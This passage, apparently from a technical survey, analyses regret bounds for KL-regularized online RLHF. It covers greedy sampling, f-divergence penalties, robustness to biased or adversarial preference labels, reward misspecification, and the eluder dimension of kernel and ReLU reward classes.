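The remaining difficulty is that the variance is taken over answers from π_s, while the learner collects its data with π_R. Zhao and colleagues solve this with an optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the least-squares estimate so that, with high probability, R is nowhere below r. Moving from π* to π_R then shifts probability towards answers with larger e, so the mean squared error is largest under π_R, the policy used to collect the data.

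If R is the highest reward that the confidence set allows, e is at most the width, and the regret is at most η/2 times the sum of squared widths, apart from the difference between average and realised widths. We already know that the i-th largest width is at most √(4β·dim_E/(i − dim_E)). Without the square, these terms add up to order √T. Squaring them turns the sum of 1/√j into a sum of 1/j, which grows only like log T:

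sum of squared widths ≤ 1/T + C²·dim_E + 4·dim_E·β·(1 + log T).

For the running example, with β = 19.8 and an eluder dimension of 10, this limits penalised regret at η = 1 to about 5,900 over a million rounds, compared with the earlier bound of 56,300 on reward regret. Ten times as many rounds would add about 900 to the penalised bound and more than triple the reward bound.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives regret of order

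η·D·log(NT/δ)

for N candidate reward functions. Here D is a version of the eluder dimension that records how large each surprise is, not just how many there are. The surprise at an input is the largest ratio |f(x) − g(x)|/√(λ + Σ(f(x_i) − g(x_i))²) over pairs of functions in the class, where λ is a small positive constant. D is the largest possible sum of squared surprises over T rounds, with each square capped at 1. For d linear features D is of order d·log T, so "logarithmic" regret here means a power of log T. Earlier analyses of the same objective got √T because they discarded the difference between the penalty terms and were left with a sum of unsquared bonuses.

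Average regret of order (log T)/T also means that the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε².

KL-UCB observes numerical rewards, so its bound contains no κ. The Bradley–Terry results below assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps κ below 5.1, so their bounds treat it as a constant. That isn't possible with a wider reward range, so the KL penalty doesn't remove the exp(R_max) factor.

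Zhao and colleagues also treat episodes of H steps with unknown dynamics. They replace the optimal policy with the learned one a step at a time and bound the effect of each replacement by a squared error. This gives regret of order η·H²·D·log(NTH/δ), where D is summed over the steps and N is now the number of value and bonus functions. The learner must see the reward at every step, and its class of value functions must be closed under the Bellman update.

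### Greedy sampling

The penalty keeps the policy random, which is a form of exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal for some reward function gives each answer a probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to drop the exploration bonus. Its learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, draws one answer from the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and compares it with an answer from the reference.

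For Bradley–Terry comparisons, their stated regret is of order e^η·D·log(NT/δ), where D now measures surprises about the reward gap between two answers. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, traced the constants through the proof and found ηe^(2η) in place of e^η. The bound for an optimistic learner has only η there, so it is smaller by a factor of e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and 485 million at η = 10.

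The theorem counts only the first answer's regret and leaves out that of the reference policy, which never improves.

The same approach works offline. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, a penalised shortfall of 0.1 requires about 12,000 comparisons drawn from the reference policy, and a shortfall of 0.01 requires about 120,000, assuming 1,000 candidate functions, η = 1 and a 5% chance of failure.

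*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the eluder dimension altogether. Any two policies that are optimal for rewards between 0 and 1 give each answer probabilities within a factor e^(2η) of each other. Data from every past round is therefore informative about every policy on the path from π* to π_R. With numerical rewards, the mean squared error under any of them is at most

72·e^(2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1)

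in round t. Adding this up over the rounds gives regret of order ηe^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ), and the same order holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

This is consistent with the earlier example of n answers of which only one has reward 1, where a learner may have to try nearly all of them. With n = 1,000, a uniform reference and η = 1, even the optimal policy gives the good answer only 0.27% of the time, so finding it barely increases the penalised objective. For the optimal policy to give it half the time, η must be about 6.9, and then e^(2η) is about a million. The difficulty of the search now appears in this penalty factor instead of the eluder dimension.

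### Preferences without a reward function

These rates don't require a reward function. Wu and colleagues also study general preferences, where the learner estimates the comparison function directly and preferences may be circular. There may be no policy that is best against every opponent, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average once both are penalised for straying from the reference policy. Regret measures how far the learner's policy falls short against its strongest penalised opponent. They prove a regret bound of order (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η))·D·log(NT/δ), which Wang and colleagues improve to ηe^η·D·log(NT/δ), apart from a smaller term. D now measures surprises in preference probabilities, and κ does not appear in the bounds.

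*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) assumes more structure but allows other penalties. If two answers have feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂, the first wins with probability μ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where μ is the link function and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. With two features, φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors, so three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next. The model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards if each feature vector has a constant entry.

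The argument requires only a strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount m (for KL, m = 1). Let X be the learner's shortfall, D₁ the distance between its policy and the strongest opponent's, and ε the typical error in Θ as it affects the learner's answers. Any policy ties with itself whatever Θ is, so an error in Θ matters to first order only through the difference between the two policies. This gives X ≤ L·D₁·ε + L·ε²/2, where L bounds the link's slope and curvature. Strong convexity also gives D₁² ≤ 2ηX/m, and substituting this shows that X is at most of order (η/m)·ε². The squared-error rate therefore comes from the penalty's curvature, not from the exponential formula for the KL optimum.

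For greedy sampling with d features, Lee and colleagues prove regret of order

min{η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, d²·√(T/C_min)},

where C_min measures how well the available answers cover the feature space. This bound contains neither an eluder dimension nor e^η, but it depends on the coverage assumption. The headline rate leaves out κ, which still affects how accurately comparisons determine Θ. They also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min², where Θ has rank at most 2r. That is worse in T but can be better when d is large and r is small.

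### Other divergences

An f-divergence replaces the logarithm in KL with another convex function of the probability ratio: D_f(π‖π_ref) is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference's answers. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give an optimistic algorithm that compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so both answers improve. For Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is of order

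η·C_f·D·log(NT/δ),

where D again concerns reward gaps. The theorem requires f′ to be invertible and the optimal policy to keep every answer possible. This excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence.

C_f is the largest value of 1/(z·f″(z)) over the probability ratios z that optimal policies can produce. For KL, f″(z) = 1/z, so C_f = 1. Adding a chi-squared term to KL changes the expression to 1/(1 + 2z), which is below 1. Some answer always has a ratio of at most 1, so C_f is still at least 1/3, and the bound improves at most threefold.

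Forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, gives C_f = z, the largest ratio. In the example with one good answer among 1,000, C_f is about 500 at η = 2. Each bound measures regret on a different objective, so the bounds can't be used to rank the penalties by how good the resulting model is.

| Method | Regret bound, up to constants | What measures exploration |
|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB, numerical rewards | η·D·log(NT/δ) | Surprises about single answers |
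| Greedy, Bradley–Terry | ηe^(2η)·D·log(NT/δ) | Surprises about reward gaps |
| Greedy, dimension-free proof | ηe^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ) | The penalty alone |
| Greedy, bilinear preferences | η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min | Feature coverage |
| Optimism, f-divergence | η·C_f·D·log(NT/δ) | Surprises about reward gaps |

The same paper on f-divergences proposes a second algorithm, which samples answers whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors and needs no bonus. Its shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/T, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples. In a simulation with 10 actions, it outperformed the optimistic algorithm.

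### Bounded regret for the top-ranked answer

A reward function can identify the best answer long before its probabilities for the other answers are right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore evaluates the zero-temperature policy, which always gives the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest. Kang proves that the total regret of this policy stays below a constant however long greedy learning runs. This total excludes regret from the randomised answers that people compare.

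Besides realizability, the theorem has two main conditions. First, the reward class must be compact, as bounded linear and neural classes usually are, and its rewards must vary continuously across answers. Second, for almost every prompt, every function in the class must give its highest-reward answer a reward at least some margin Δ above that of any other answer.

The margin condition is very restrictive because it allows real learning only if the function class falls into separate pieces. Under the condition, two functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere must have the same best answer. If steps this small connect every pair of functions in the class, as they do for linear rewards with weights in a box, then all the functions have the same best answer, and the learner can identify it without any labels.

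Kang acknowledges that the linear class in the paper's experiment violates the condition because it contains the zero function, under which all answers tie. Even so, the zero-temperature policy was making almost no mistakes well before round 100, in 50 runs at each of three values of η.

A margin for the true function alone is enough for bounded regret. With that margin, any function that picks wrong answers must differ noticeably from the true one. If the class is compact, such a function's expected log loss exceeds the true function's by at least a fixed amount, so the chance that it fits best falls exponentially with the number of labels. Assuming the margin for the whole class only makes the constant the same whichever function is true.

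Even the weaker condition can fail. If prompts and rewards vary continuously and different prompts have different best answers, the two best answers will be nearly tied on some prompts. Kang avoided this in the experiment by using a finite set of 20,000 prompts and testing candidate problems until one, the 47th, had a reward gap of at least 0.2 between the two best answers on every prompt.

The constant can also be enormous. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, η = 1, and every function that picks wrong answers has an expected log loss at least 0.1 higher than the true reward function's on pairs drawn from the reference policy. With a cover of 1,000 functions, Kang's formula gives a bound of about 2.4 billion times the largest possible loss in one round.

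### Weakening the penalty towards plain reward

Logarithmic regret on the penalised objective does not guarantee logarithmic regret in reward. With two answers worth 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the optimal penalised policy gives the worse answer 27% of the time. A learner that follows this policy from the start has no penalised regret, but over a million rounds it loses about 269,000 units of reward compared with always giving the better answer. At η = 5 it loses about 6,700, and for any fixed η the loss grows linearly with the number of rounds.

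Raising η reduces this loss but weakens the regret bound. Let p be the probability that the reference gives the best answer. A policy that always gives that answer pays a penalty of log(1/p)/η, so the best penalised value is at most that far below the best reward. Therefore

reward regret ≤ T·log(1/p)/η + penalised regret.

If the penalised regret is at most ηG, where G = D·log(NT/δ) up to constants, the best choice is η = √(T·log(1/p)/G). The total is then 2√(G·T·log(1/p)), which again grows as √T. The factor log(1/p) can be large for text. For example, it is about 69 if the best answer has 100 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of one half.

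Greedy sampling does much worse by this calculation. The factor e^(2η) prevents η from growing faster than about half of log T, so the bound on reward regret is only of order T/log T.

The penalised bound itself also levels off. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* shows that optimistic algorithms have penalised regret of order min{ηD, √(DT)}, up to logarithms, for numerical rewards and for comparisons. For A unrelated options with numerical rewards, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, locate the change at η = √(T/A):

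| Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/A) | ηA·(log T)² | ηA·log T |
| η above √(T/A) | √(AT·log T) | √(AT) |

The upper bounds omit logarithms of A and 1/δ, and the lower bounds omit constants. The linear growth in η is therefore unavoidable until the ordinary rate applies.

With 10 options and a million rounds, the change comes at η = 316. A penalised policy starts to separate two options clearly when their rewards differ by about 1/η, here 0.003. This is roughly the smallest difference a learner can detect from a million noisy rewards divided among 10 options. With a weaker penalty, the policy has to separate options whose rewards differ by too little for the learner to detect.

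Wang and colleagues ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB on a small problem with three prompts, three answers and five candidate functions, for 5,000 rounds at values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB at small and moderate η. As η grew, the greedy policy could settle on a worse answer and stop trying the others, like the greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's two-option example, and KL-UCB eventually had lower regret.

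## Labels that deviate from the assumed preference model

The regret bounds discussed so far assume that one reward function in the learner's class generates every label, apart from independent noise. This assumption can fail because labellers share a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, because an adversary alters labels to steer the model, or because people judge honestly and consistently by a reward function outside the class. Collecting more labels averages out independent noise, but it doesn't remove any of these errors.

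### The imperfection budget

Shi and colleagues consider M sources of labels, which may be people, reward models or automated tests. In each episode, every source compares the same new trajectory with one from the fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the new trajectory with probability p_k, and source m prefers it with probability p_k^m. The imperfection budget ω limits each source's total deviation from the ideal:

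|p₁^m − p₁| + … + |p_K^m − p_K| ≤ ω.

Within this limit, the deviations can differ between sources and depend on everything that has happened so far. The sources must label independently, given the two trajectories.

Averaging the M labels reduces the noise scale from 1/2 to 1/(2√M). It doesn't reduce the budget, because all the sources may deviate in the same direction, for example by favouring long answers.

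When the dynamics are known, Shi and colleagues prove regret of order

Õ(√(K/M) + ω),

leaving out the number of features. With K = 10,000 episodes, M = 4 sources and ω = 10, this is about 50 + 10 = 60, ignoring constants.

Over 10,000 episodes, a budget of 10 allows an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points per label. A constant bias of five percentage points gives ω = 500 after 10,000 episodes and 50,000 after a million. The regret bound then grows in proportion to K, so it no longer guarantees that the average regret falls towards zero.

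The budget also counts some harmless biases. Suppose every source reports the opposite of its judgment at random 10% of the time. A trajectory that should win 90% of comparisons then wins 82%, which uses up 0.08 of the budget. But each policy's win rate changes from L to 0.1 + 0.8L, so the best policy stays the same. The theorem's bound is no tighter in this case because it has to hold for the worst deviations that fit the budget.

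### Why the two terms are unavoidable

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order max(√(K/M), ω). The √(K/M) term applies even with perfect labels. In their example, one action beats the reference slightly more than half the time and the others beat it exactly half the time. The advantage is too small for the learner to detect reliably from MK labels.

The second part uses two actions. The better one beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The sources stay within the budget because they deviate from the ideal by ω/K, and only when the learner picks the better action. Their labels carry no information about which action is better, so averaged over both cases, the learner picks the worse one half the time and loses ω/2 in total. With the numbers above, the advantage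 is 0.001 and the loss is 5.

The upper bound has the best possible dependence on K, M and ω, because the sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one. Extra labellers help little once √(K/M) falls to ω, which happens here at 100 labellers.

### When the learner ignores the errors

Shi and colleagues state that regret can be at least of order min(ω√K, K) for a learner that pools all the labels, fits them by ordinary least squares, and uses a confidence set that allows only for random noise. In the example, that is about 1,000 instead of 60.

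Their proof takes this rate from earlier work on bandits. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an upper bound for learners that enlarge their confidence sets to allow for the errors. A learner that allows only for noise can do even worse, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose policy A beats the reference 90% of the time and policy B 50% of the time. Whenever the learner runs A, all four sources prefer its trajectory with only 10% probability, which uses 0.8 of the budget. The learner is optimistic and gives each policy its own confidence interval, whose upper limit fails one time in 10,000.

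After eight trials of A, the learner estimates from 32 labels that A's win rate is about 0.10, with an upper limit of 0.48. As long as B's confidence interval contains its true win rate, B's upper limit stays above 0.50 and the learner never runs A again. The sources have used only 6.4 of their budget of 10, but the learner loses 0.4 in nearly every later episode, or about 4,000 in total. More sources would make this worse, because A's interval would narrow faster and the learner would drop A after fewer false reports.

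### Discounting uncertain episodes

He et al. fix the problem for linear rewards by giving some labels less weight. The learner's uncertainty about an input with features φ is u = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where V is the matrix from the linear eluder proof. An error c in that input's label can move the estimate by up to |c|·u, in the same units as the confidence radius.

Early on, the uncertainty u can be of order 1, so errors that add up to C can add about C to a radius that would otherwise be of order √d. The regret bound multiplies this radius by the sum of the uncertainties, which is of order √(dK), so the bound is of order d√K + C√(dK).

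He and colleagues instead give each label the weight

w = min(1, α/u)

and use the same weights in V. An error of size c now moves the estimate by at most |c|·w·u, which is never more than α|c|. All the errors together add at most αC to the radius, so setting α = √d/C keeps it of order √d.

The learner pays for this by learning less from the discounted rounds. In those rounds w = α/u, so u = w·u²/α. The determinant argument limits the sum of w·u² to order d, so these uncertainties add up to about d/α = C√d. Multiplying by the radius gives dC, and the total regret is

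Õ(d√K + dC).

This regret bound matches the known lower bounds for both of its terms, up to logarithmic factors. The learner still chooses uncertain inputs, but it gives their labels less weight because it has few other labels to check them against.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the weights to general reward classes. It replaces u with a weighted form of the surprise from Zhao and colleagues' KL-UCB bound. When the errors total ζ, the regret is of order √(dim_E·T·log N) + ζ·dim_E, up to logarithmic factors.

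The proof for the linear case relies on a scaled-down linear function still being in the class, which isn't true of reward classes in general. Ye and colleagues therefore sort the rounds into groups with similar weights. Within a group the weights nearly cancel, so the usual eluder argument applies.

### The algorithm for several sources

Shi and colleagues apply these weights to pairs of trajectories. Their algorithm fits the comparison function to all M labels of each pair by weighted least squares, which is equivalent to fitting the average label. It estimates the dynamics by weighted value-targeted regression. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic win rate against the reference, accounting for uncertainty about both the comparison function and the dynamics.

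The algorithm also filters its past data. Its uncertainty bonuses depend on the whole history, and the set of possible bonus functions can become too complex for a covering argument. The filter works as follows:

1. For each past comparison, compute its importance, which is the largest share it can contribute to the total weighted squared difference between two candidate functions.
2. Keep the comparison with a probability p proportional to its importance, capped at 1.
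3. If it survives, count it 1/p times.

Sums over the filtered data equal sums over the full data on average, and with high probability are within a relative error of about ε. The algorithm filters the observed transitions in the same way.

For general classes and unknown dynamics, the regret is of order

√(d_T·K·log N_T/M) + ω(d_T + d_P) + √(d_P·H·K·log N_P) + HKε,

up to logarithms. Here d_T and N_T are the eluder dimension and covering number for differences between comparison functions, and d_P and N_P are those for differences between the dynamics model's predictions.

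Only the first term shrinks as M grows. Extra labellers judge the same two trajectories, so they provide no new information about the dynamics. The third term can easily dominate. For linear dynamics with d features, it is √(H²d³K) (Shi et al.). With 10 features, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, this is about 31,600, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 10,000. The figure of 60 therefore applies only when the learner knows the dynamics.

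The last term also limits how much the filter can discard. The filter keeps at most order dim_E/ε² distinct samples, up to logarithmic factors. Holding HKε to order √K requires ε to be about 1/(H√K), which makes this limit dim_E·H²·K. That is more than the K comparisons collected, so at this accuracy the theorem doesn't show that the filter discards any of them.

### Choosing a budget in advance

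The weights and confidence sets require a value for ω, which a developer usually won't know. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing an upper limit ω̄ instead. The bound then holds with ω̄ in place of ω if the true budget is at most ω̄, but there is no guarantee if the budget is larger. With known dynamics, ω̄ = √(K/M) is a natural choice because it raises the bound by only a constant factor. In the example, this choice covers budgets up to 50.

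He et al. prove that some limit on the corruption an algorithm can withstand is unavoidable for linear bandits. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, then corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret linear in K on some problem. An algorithm with the near-optimal R = d√K can therefore withstand corruption only up to about √K, while one with a larger R may withstand more.

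This result concerns an adversary that sees the learner's choice before altering the reward. He et al. note that if the adversary must commit before seeing that choice, an existing method called COBE can achieve the same regret without knowing C.

### Flipped labels in dueling bandits

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the adversary sees both the chosen pair and the person's answer, and can flip up to C labels. The algorithm, RCDB, fits linear rewards by maximum likelihood with the same kind of weights. It then picks the pair with the highest total estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between the two answers. Its regret is of order

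κ(d√T + dC),

up to logarithms. (The paper writes 1/κ, because its κ is the smallest slope.) A lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can do better for every link function. The proof uses a link that has a slope of only 1/κ even for evenly matched answers.

For the logistic link, the version of the algorithm mentioned earlier has a regret bound with no κ in the √T term, but κ remains in the corruption term, which is of order d·B·κ·C for rewards between −B and B. The adversary can concentrate its flips on pairs where the link is nearly flat. Uncorrupted labels so rarely favor the lower-reward option there that a single false label favoring it is strong evidence for a smaller reward gap. With d = 10 and B = 5, each flip adds about 1.1 million to the bound, ignoring constants, although the regret in any one round is at most 20.

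### A true reward outside the class

Suppose the true reward isn't in the class, but some candidate in the class is within ε of it everywhere. By the same calculation as for covers, the candidate's Bradley–Terry probabilities are wrong by at most ε/2. If we treat this candidate as the ideal judge, K honest labels can deviate from it by a total of up to εK/2. This budget grows linearly with K, as it does for a constant bias.

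He et al. also substitute C = εK into their regret bound for linear bandits with numerical rewards, which gives d√K + dεK. They report that the best possible second term is √d·εK, up to logarithms. An elimination algorithm like the one in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) achieves this. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves that every algorithm has regret linear in K on some problem of this kind. With d = 100 features and an approximation error of ε = 0.01, average regret can therefore stay near 0.1, ten times the approximation error.

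*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) handles approximation error in the eluder-dimension framework by adjusting the confidence region. This keeps the best approximation in the region, but it can't recover information that the function class can't represent.

The earlier example, in which one answer has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, shows why a small error can matter so much. In 10,000 dimensions, there are a million unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are all below 0.075 in absolute value. If these vectors are the features of a million answers, the linear function whose weights equal the good answer's features is within 0.075 of the true reward everywhere, but the learner may still have to try most of the answers. If the allowed error is 0.092, the same construction works for a billion answers.

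*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) explains why such examples don't contradict the regret bounds based on the eluder dimension. Those bounds assume that the true reward is in the class, and in these examples it isn't. The features allow an accurate approximation of the reward but give the learner almost no information about where to look for the best action.

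### When approximation error is harmless

Approximation error need not change the best action if that action is clearly better than the others. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees numerical rewards and acts in a deterministic system. It assumes that some function in the learner's class is within δ of the optimal Q-function, and that the best action's value exceeds the second best's by at least ρ. If δ is at most a constant times ρ/√dim_E, the paper's algorithm finds the optimal policy with a number of trajectories proportional to dim_E. Well above this threshold, some problems with linear function classes require exponentially many trajectories.

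The square root comes from adding up errors over the recorded values. Suppose the learner has recorded n values without noise. The best approximation g misses each by at most δ, so its total squared error is at most nδ². The best-fitting function f does at least as well, so f and g are within 2δ√n of each other on the recorded inputs. If a new input is dependent on them at that scale, f is within 2δ√n + δ of the truth there. The learner needs to record only the values it can't predict, so n is at most the eluder dimension, dim_E. If dim_E is 100 and the gap is 0.5, f ranks the best action first as long as δ is below about 0.012.

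For linear contextual bandits, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds a similar threshold. Once the misspecification error exceeds about Δ/√d, where Δ is the sub-optimality gap and d is the feature dimension, regret can grow linearly for as long as there are more actions than rounds. Once there are more rounds than actions, a learner can ignore the features and estimate each action separately, with regret of order (number of actions)·log K/Δ after K rounds. This bound is of little use when the actions are all possible answers to a prompt, because there are too many of them.

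These thresholds describe the worst case, and a badly wrong reward function can still lead to the right choice. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies "robust regions" of problems where standard bandit algorithms keep sublinear regret despite large approximation errors. For example, suppose three answers have a single feature equal to 1, 2 and 3, and true rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Every function of the form wx misses at least one of these rewards by 0.3 or more. But if the observed averages are accurate, least squares gives a positive w whichever answers the learner has tried and however often, so the fitted function correctly ranks the third answer first.

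## How large the eluder dimension is for kernel and neural reward models

The regret bounds hold for any reward class, but they are useful only when the eluder dimension is moderate. So far, they have mostly been useful for linear and generalized linear rewards, whereas developers train reward models that are neural networks with billions of weights. Kernel classes lie between the two, and the proof for linear rewards applies to them almost unchanged.

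### Information gain

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are by taking the dot product of their feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries. Weighted sums of these features form a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel reward class contains the functions in this space whose weight vector has length at most S.

Counting features is no use when there are infinitely many, but the determinant from the linear proof still works. For n inputs, the information gain is

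log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the n × n table of similarities between them. If the true function were a random draw from a Gaussian process with this kernel, this would be twice the information that n labels with noise variance λ carry about it. Write G(n) for the largest information gain that any n inputs can achieve.

With λ = (ε/2S)², each ε-independent input multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2. A sequence of n such inputs therefore has an information gain above n·log(3/2), so no such sequence exists when G(n) ≤ n·log(3/2). *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) calls the smallest n that meets this condition the critical information gain. In the earlier example with one feature and ε = 0.1, G(n) is log(1 + 400n) and the critical information gain is 23, while the true eluder dimension is 10.

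They also prove a converse. If the class contains every function with weights of length at most S, any input that raises the information gain by more than log 2 is ε-independent of the inputs before it. Information gain has diminishing returns, so the inputs can always be ordered with the largest increases first, and a set with a large information gain must then begin with a long independent sequence. The two measures therefore agree up to a factor of order log(1/ε). (The paper calls the factor constant, but the logarithm appears in its theorem.)

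Regret bounds based on information gain and on the eluder dimension can still differ greatly. Huang and colleagues compare the two for kernel reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. For one-dimensional inputs and a kernel whose i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−20), the information-gain bound grows like T^0.60. The eluder-dimension bound grows like T^1.42, which is useless because regret can't grow faster than T. The proof of the eluder-dimension bound squares the dimension and measures it at a scale that is probably much finer than necessary.

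### Learning from preferences in kernel MDPs

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove a regret bound for a learner that runs two policies per episode and sees only which trajectory a person prefers. Both the rewards and the unknown dynamics belong to a kernel class. The main case is the Matérn family of kernels, in which a parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. If each state–action pair is a point in d dimensions, the kernel's i-th eigenvalue decays at the rate i^(−p), with p = 2ν/d + 1.

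Their algorithm, PROSTO, fits the reward by maximum likelihood with a penalty on the length of the weight vector. Like Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI, it explores by adding random noise to the fitted reward, because a bonus for an uncertain trajectory would require knowing the trajectory in advance. It then plans backwards from the last step, using each fitted value function to compute the labels for the step before.

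Planning backwards causes the main difficulty. The value function at step h + 1 depends on the same data that the learner uses to fit step h, so the confidence bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and the proof must cover them all. For linear MDPs the log covering number grows only like log(1/α) at scale α, so a very fine cover costs almost nothing. For Matérn kernels it is of order

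(R²/α²)^(1/(p−1)) + (B²/(λα²))^(2/(p−1)),

where R is the largest norm of a fitted function, B is the confidence width and λ is the penalty in the regression for the dynamics. Both exponents blow up as p approaches 1.

PROSTO controls this number in three ways. A strong penalty on the reward weights keeps R small. A large λ keeps B²/λ bounded, which limits the complexity of the uncertainty bonuses. The scale α balances the number of functions in the cover, which grows as α shrinks, against a rounding error of order α√K in the confidence width. With λ of order K^(2/(p+1)) and α of order K^(−(p−1)/(2(p+1))), the square root of the log covering number, √λ and the rounding error all grow like K^(1/(p+1)).

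The random noise needs a separate argument because a draw from a Gaussian process is almost surely too rough to belong to the kernel's function space. But with high probability it lies within α of a moderate-norm function in that space, so covering those functions is enough. By contrast, comparing whole trajectories adds little complexity. The features of a comparison are a sum of 2H signed feature vectors, and K comparisons have an information gain of at most order (KH²/λ′)^(1/p), where λ′ is the penalty on the reward weights.

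The resulting regret is of order

κ·H³·K^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))),

up to logarithms, where the power of H is slightly smaller in the leading term. This always grows more slowly than K, and Pavlovic and colleagues report that no earlier algorithm achieved that for preferences in kernel MDPs. The algorithm also runs in time polynomial in K. But the rate depends heavily on d, as a calculation for ν = 2.5 shows. The second column solves G(n) = n for the Matérn rate with S = 1 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants.

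| Input dimension d | Eluder dimension, roughly | Regret grows like | Episodes needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | K^0.80 | 33 times as many |
| 10 | 160,000 | K^0.97 | a billion times as many |
| 100 | 10^52 | K^0.9994 | 10^518 times as many |

Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so a Matérn kernel on that representation gives a regret bound too loose to be useful. Smoothness is too weak an assumption in high dimensions, because a smooth function can still have a separate small bump in each of an enormous number of places.

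### A single ReLU unit

Neural networks can make such bumps with very few weights. A network with one rectified linear unit (ReLU) gives a d-dimensional input x the reward max(w·x + b, 0), which takes d + 1 weights, counting the bias b. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this class is still at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) when the vector of weights and bias has length at most 2.

The construction is geometric. Choose many unit vectors such that the dot product of any two is at most 1 − ε. For each chosen vector u, take the reward function

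f_u(x) = max(u·x − (1 − ε), 0).

The reward function for a chosen vector u equals ε at u, is positive only on the part of the sphere around u, and is 0 at every other chosen vector. A learner that has seen zeros at all the other vectors still can't tell whether the reward at u is 0 or ε, so the chosen vectors form an independent sequence in any order. This construction works when the vectors are at least √(2ε) apart, and the number of points that fit on a sphere at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with d. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the eluder dimension is about 10^35. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently found a similar bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*.

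The flat part of the ReLU makes the eluder dimension large. In a linear class, a reward of 0 at x gives an exact equation for the weights, and d such equations usually determine them. In the ReLU class, a reward of 0 shows only that x is outside the bump, which rules out hardly any weight vectors. Comparisons don't help either, since two answers outside the bump have equal rewards and either is equally likely to be preferred.

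A single leaky ReLU unit, which has a small positive slope a where the ReLU is flat, avoids the problem, but two units are enough to bring it back. If s(z) is the leaky ReLU, then s(z) + a·s(−z) is 0 for negative z and (1 − a²)·z for positive z, which is an ordinary ReLU multiplied by a constant.

### Classes that are small without being linear

Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension can be much larger or much smaller than the number of features a class needs, although the known examples with a small eluder dimension were nearly all linear or generalized linear. They define the generalized rank of a class as the fewest features with which every function in it can be written as an increasing function of a weighted sum. For the ReLU unit, this rank is at most d + 1, while the eluder dimension is exponential in d. For parity functions, the rank is much larger than the eluder dimension.

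A parity function takes d inputs, each 1 or −1, and multiplies together some fixed subset of them. There are 2^d such functions, and their generalized rank is at least 2^(d/2) − 1, but their eluder dimension is at most d. If we write 1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each parity becomes a sum modulo 2, so earlier values determine the value at a new input unless that input is linearly independent of the earlier ones modulo 2. For d = 100, the eluder dimension is at most 100, while the number of features is more than 10^15. However, parities aren't a plausible model of what people like, and the result doesn't lower the figure for neural networks.

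For functions with only two values, Li and colleagues also identify what makes the dimension large. Fix a base function in the class. The star number is the largest number of inputs such that, for each of them, some function in the class differs from the base at that input and agrees with it at all the others. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each position, some function agrees with the base before that position and differs from it from there on. The class with a single good answer is the standard example of a large star number, and step functions have a large threshold dimension. If m is the larger of the two numbers, then

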